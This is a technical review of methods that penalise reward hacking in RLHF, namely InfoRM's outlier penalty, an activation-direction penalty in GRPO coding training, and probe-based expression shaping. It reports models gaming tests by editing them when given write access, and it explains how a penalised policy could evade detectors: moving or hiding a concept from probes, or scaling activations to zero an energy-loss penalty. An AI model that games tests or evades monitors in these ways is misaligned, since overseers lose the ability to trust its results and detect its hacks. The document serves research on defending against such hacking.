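### Penalising outliers in a reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* moves the measurement out of the policy model. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short vector, typically of 128 numbers, and learns to keep mainly the information that predicts human preferences. The penalty, called IBL, is the distance between an answer's vector s and the vectors of SFT answers:

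r̂ = r − γ · √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

μ is the average SFT vector, Σ describes how SFT vectors vary, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a shift from μ relative to the usual spread in that direction. If SFT vectors have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a shift of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first and 10 in the second.

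The paper justifies the penalty as a form of pessimism. The reward model is less reliable for answers unlike those it was trained on, so their reward should be assumed to be low. But the penalty would also lower the reward for a good answer that is unlike anything the SFT model writes.

With Llama3-8B and GPT-4 as judge, InfoRM with IBL won 43.6% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 17.9% on Anthropic-Harmless, where InfoRM alone still led to some hacking. On Anthropic-Helpful, where InfoRM alone did not lead to hacking, adding IBL won 25.8% and lost 20.8%. Against InfoRM with a KL penalty, InfoRM with IBL won 62.4% and lost 16.8% on Anthropic-Helpful, but won only 32.0% and lost 26.0% on Anthropic-Harmless. The KL penalty seems to have handled the hacking nearly as well as IBL but to have reduced helpfulness more.

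IBL's benefit also shrank when hacking was less likely. Across the four models in the main experiments, its lead over InfoRM alone on harmless prompts was 15 to 26 percentage points. The lead was about 9 points in a run trained on twice as many helpful prompts as harmless ones. This is consistent with IBL's penalty removing hacks, but any limit on drift would also help more when there is more hacking to prevent.

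The paper also counts a low share of outliers under IBL as evidence of success, but this is circular because the same distance defines both the outliers and the penalty. The GPT-4 comparisons are more informative. A useful control, which the paper did not run, would penalise the equivalent distance in an ordinary reward model. The paper compared its reward model with an ordinary one only for detecting hacks, and found that outliers in the ordinary model did not reliably correspond to hacks.

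### Penalising a concept direction in coding tasks

Wu and Tang penalise a direction in the policy model's hidden states, at 60% to 75% of the model's depth rather than in the last layer. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, with one sentence in each pair about gaming a measure and the other about doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in hidden states over 60 of these pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. In detection tests, this direction had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing wordiness, formality and code style.

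Their method, Advantage Modification, works inside GRPO:

1. Project each answer's hidden state onto the shortcut direction.
2. Standardise the scores within the group of answers to the same prompt, giving z.
3. Reduce the reward of every answer whose z is above zero.
4. Compute the GRPO advantages from the reduced rewards.

In step 3, the more successful version multiplies the reward by 1 − α · sigmoid(z). The results below come from models trained with write access to the tests. The researchers kept this access when measuring hacking and removed it when measuring coding accuracy.

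| Training method | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: LeetCode accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: LeetCode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a Claude 4.5 Haiku judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

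Ordinary training without write access reached 15.2% and 6.8% accuracy, so the penalty recovered much of the lost coding ability. The penalty also cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% on Qwen3-8B. It has a modest advantage over the language-model judge, but the judge doesn't require access to hidden states.

The penalty can make a reward negative, which is harsher than Wu and Tang's word "discount" suggests. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before the penalty. With z = 1 and α = 1, it keeps 0.94 points, still more than the 0.5 for code that only compiles. With α = 2, the setting in the table, it gets −1.62. This change of sign may explain why Phi-4-mini's hack rate fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2. With this setting, an honest solution with an above-average shortcut score also loses its whole reward, though accuracy barely changed in runs without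 the loophole.

The paper describes using the hidden state of the *prompt's* last token, which cannot be right as written. In these models, that state does not depend on the answer that follows, so all answers in a group would have the same score, apart from rounding, and the penalty would have no effect. The researchers presumably used a token from the answer, but anyone repeating the method should check this.

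A more serious problem arises when every answer in a group is a hack. Suppose two of four hacks have z = 1 and two have z = −1. Their rewards become −1.62, −1.62, 3.5 and 3.5, and GRPO gives the two hacks with z = −1 a positive advantage. Training would then favour hacks that the shortcut direction does not detect. Wu and Tang penalise only above-average scores to avoid rewarding such evasion, but the normalisation in step 4 rewards it anyway. They tested the unrelated directions only as detectors, so it is unknown whether a penalty based on one of them would also reduce hacking.

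### How a penalised signal stops being informative

A signal can warn of hacking because hacks tend to raise it. Penalising the signal favours honest answers, but it also favours any hack that earns the reward without raising the signal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

Suppose 9% of answers contain a hack that raises the signal and 1% contain one that doesn't. The alarm can detect 90% of the hacks. After training with the penalty, the detectable hack falls to 0.5% of answers and the undetectable one grows to 5%. Total hacking falls from 10% to 5.5%, so the penalty helps. But the alarm now detects only about 9% of the hacks, and its low reading makes the run look almost free of hacking.

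Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, study how this happens inside a network. They call it expression shaping when training penalises answers in which a "reader", such as a probe, detects an unwanted concept. For a score z and a penalty ρ(z), the gradient has two parts (leaving out the sum over tokens):

E[ ρ(z) · ∇ log π(answer) ] + E[ ρ′(z) · ∇z ]

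The first part makes answers with a high penalty less likely. The second changes the network so that the same answer gets a lower score. Detaching the score (treating it as a fixed number) removes the second part. EPPO does this automatically because its penalty is part of the reward.

Fel and colleagues found in reinforcement learning experiments that expression shaping could suppress reward hacking while preserving honest performance. When gradients flowed through the score, the original detector became much less accurate even though hacking had fallen. Training a new linear probe on the changed model restored detection. The original probes remained largely reliable when the score was detached so that no gradients flowed through it.

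They identify three ways a probe can lose a concept. The concept can move to a different direction, where a new linear probe can find it again. Training can erase it from that layer, so no probe there will work. Or it can remain in a form that a linear probe can't read. For example, if honest answers all have a value of 0 along some direction and hacks have values of +3 or −3 equally often, both groups average 0. A linear probe on that value fails to separate them, but the squared value is always 0 for honest answers and 9 for hacks.

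Energy loss has no parameters to retrain, and scaling up the last block's output is an easy way to hide a change from it. In the toy case from the section on activation size, training changed that output to (4, −0.5, 0, 0), and energy loss rose from 3 to 5.5. Multiplying the output by 1.56 gives roughly (6.22, −0.78, 0, 0), which has an L1 norm of 7, so energy loss returns to 3 and the penalty is zero. The model still writes the same hack because the final normalisation cancels the scaling.

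EPPO gives the policy model no direct incentive to do this, because the scaling doesn't change which answers the model samples. If a team added the energy loss penalty to the training loss and let gradients flow through it, training could directly encourage the scaling. It is therefore safer to keep the penalty in the reward.

### Keeping one measurement out of training

Even when the score is detached, each update to the policy model changes the hidden states that the probe reads. Reading them from a frozen copy of the model avoids this. In an experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues took the reward from a difference-of-means direction in a frozen copy of the initial policy model. At the same level of usefulness, the answers were less harmful than with the continuously updated probes they tested, and the trained model remained easier to monitor.

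This suggests that a penalty should come from a frozen model, so that the policy model can lower the penalty only by changing its text. But freezing is not complete protection, because policy models still learn to exploit the reward model in RLHF, which is usually frozen too.

A natural frozen version of energy loss is the SFT model's energy loss on the policy model's answers. In the earlier example, where energy loss rose by 2.5, a frozen penalty would apply only to the 1.5 that came from the change in the text. Miao and colleagues did not test this version.

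A team should keep at least one measurement out of the reward, whatever it penalises. A second probe trained on the same examples is a poor choice, because it may use nearly the same direction as the first and fail at the same time. A stricter checker or people reading a random sample of answers would be more independent.

That measurement should also not be used to choose η or the final checkpoint. A team that tries eight values of η, saves 20 checkpoints for each, and picks the best of the 160 models by one score is optimising that score, even though no gradient passes through it. Miao and colleagues appear to have chosen η by win rate as judged by GPT-4, so their human comparison is the more independent result.

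Before relying again on a signal that was penalised in training, the team should label a few hundred new answers with the held-out check and recompute the signal's AUROC. Wu and Tang found that their shortcut direction barely moved during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, but they checked this only in models trained without the penalty. They don't report whether the direction still detects the 15% to 25% of answers that remained hacks after training with the penalty.
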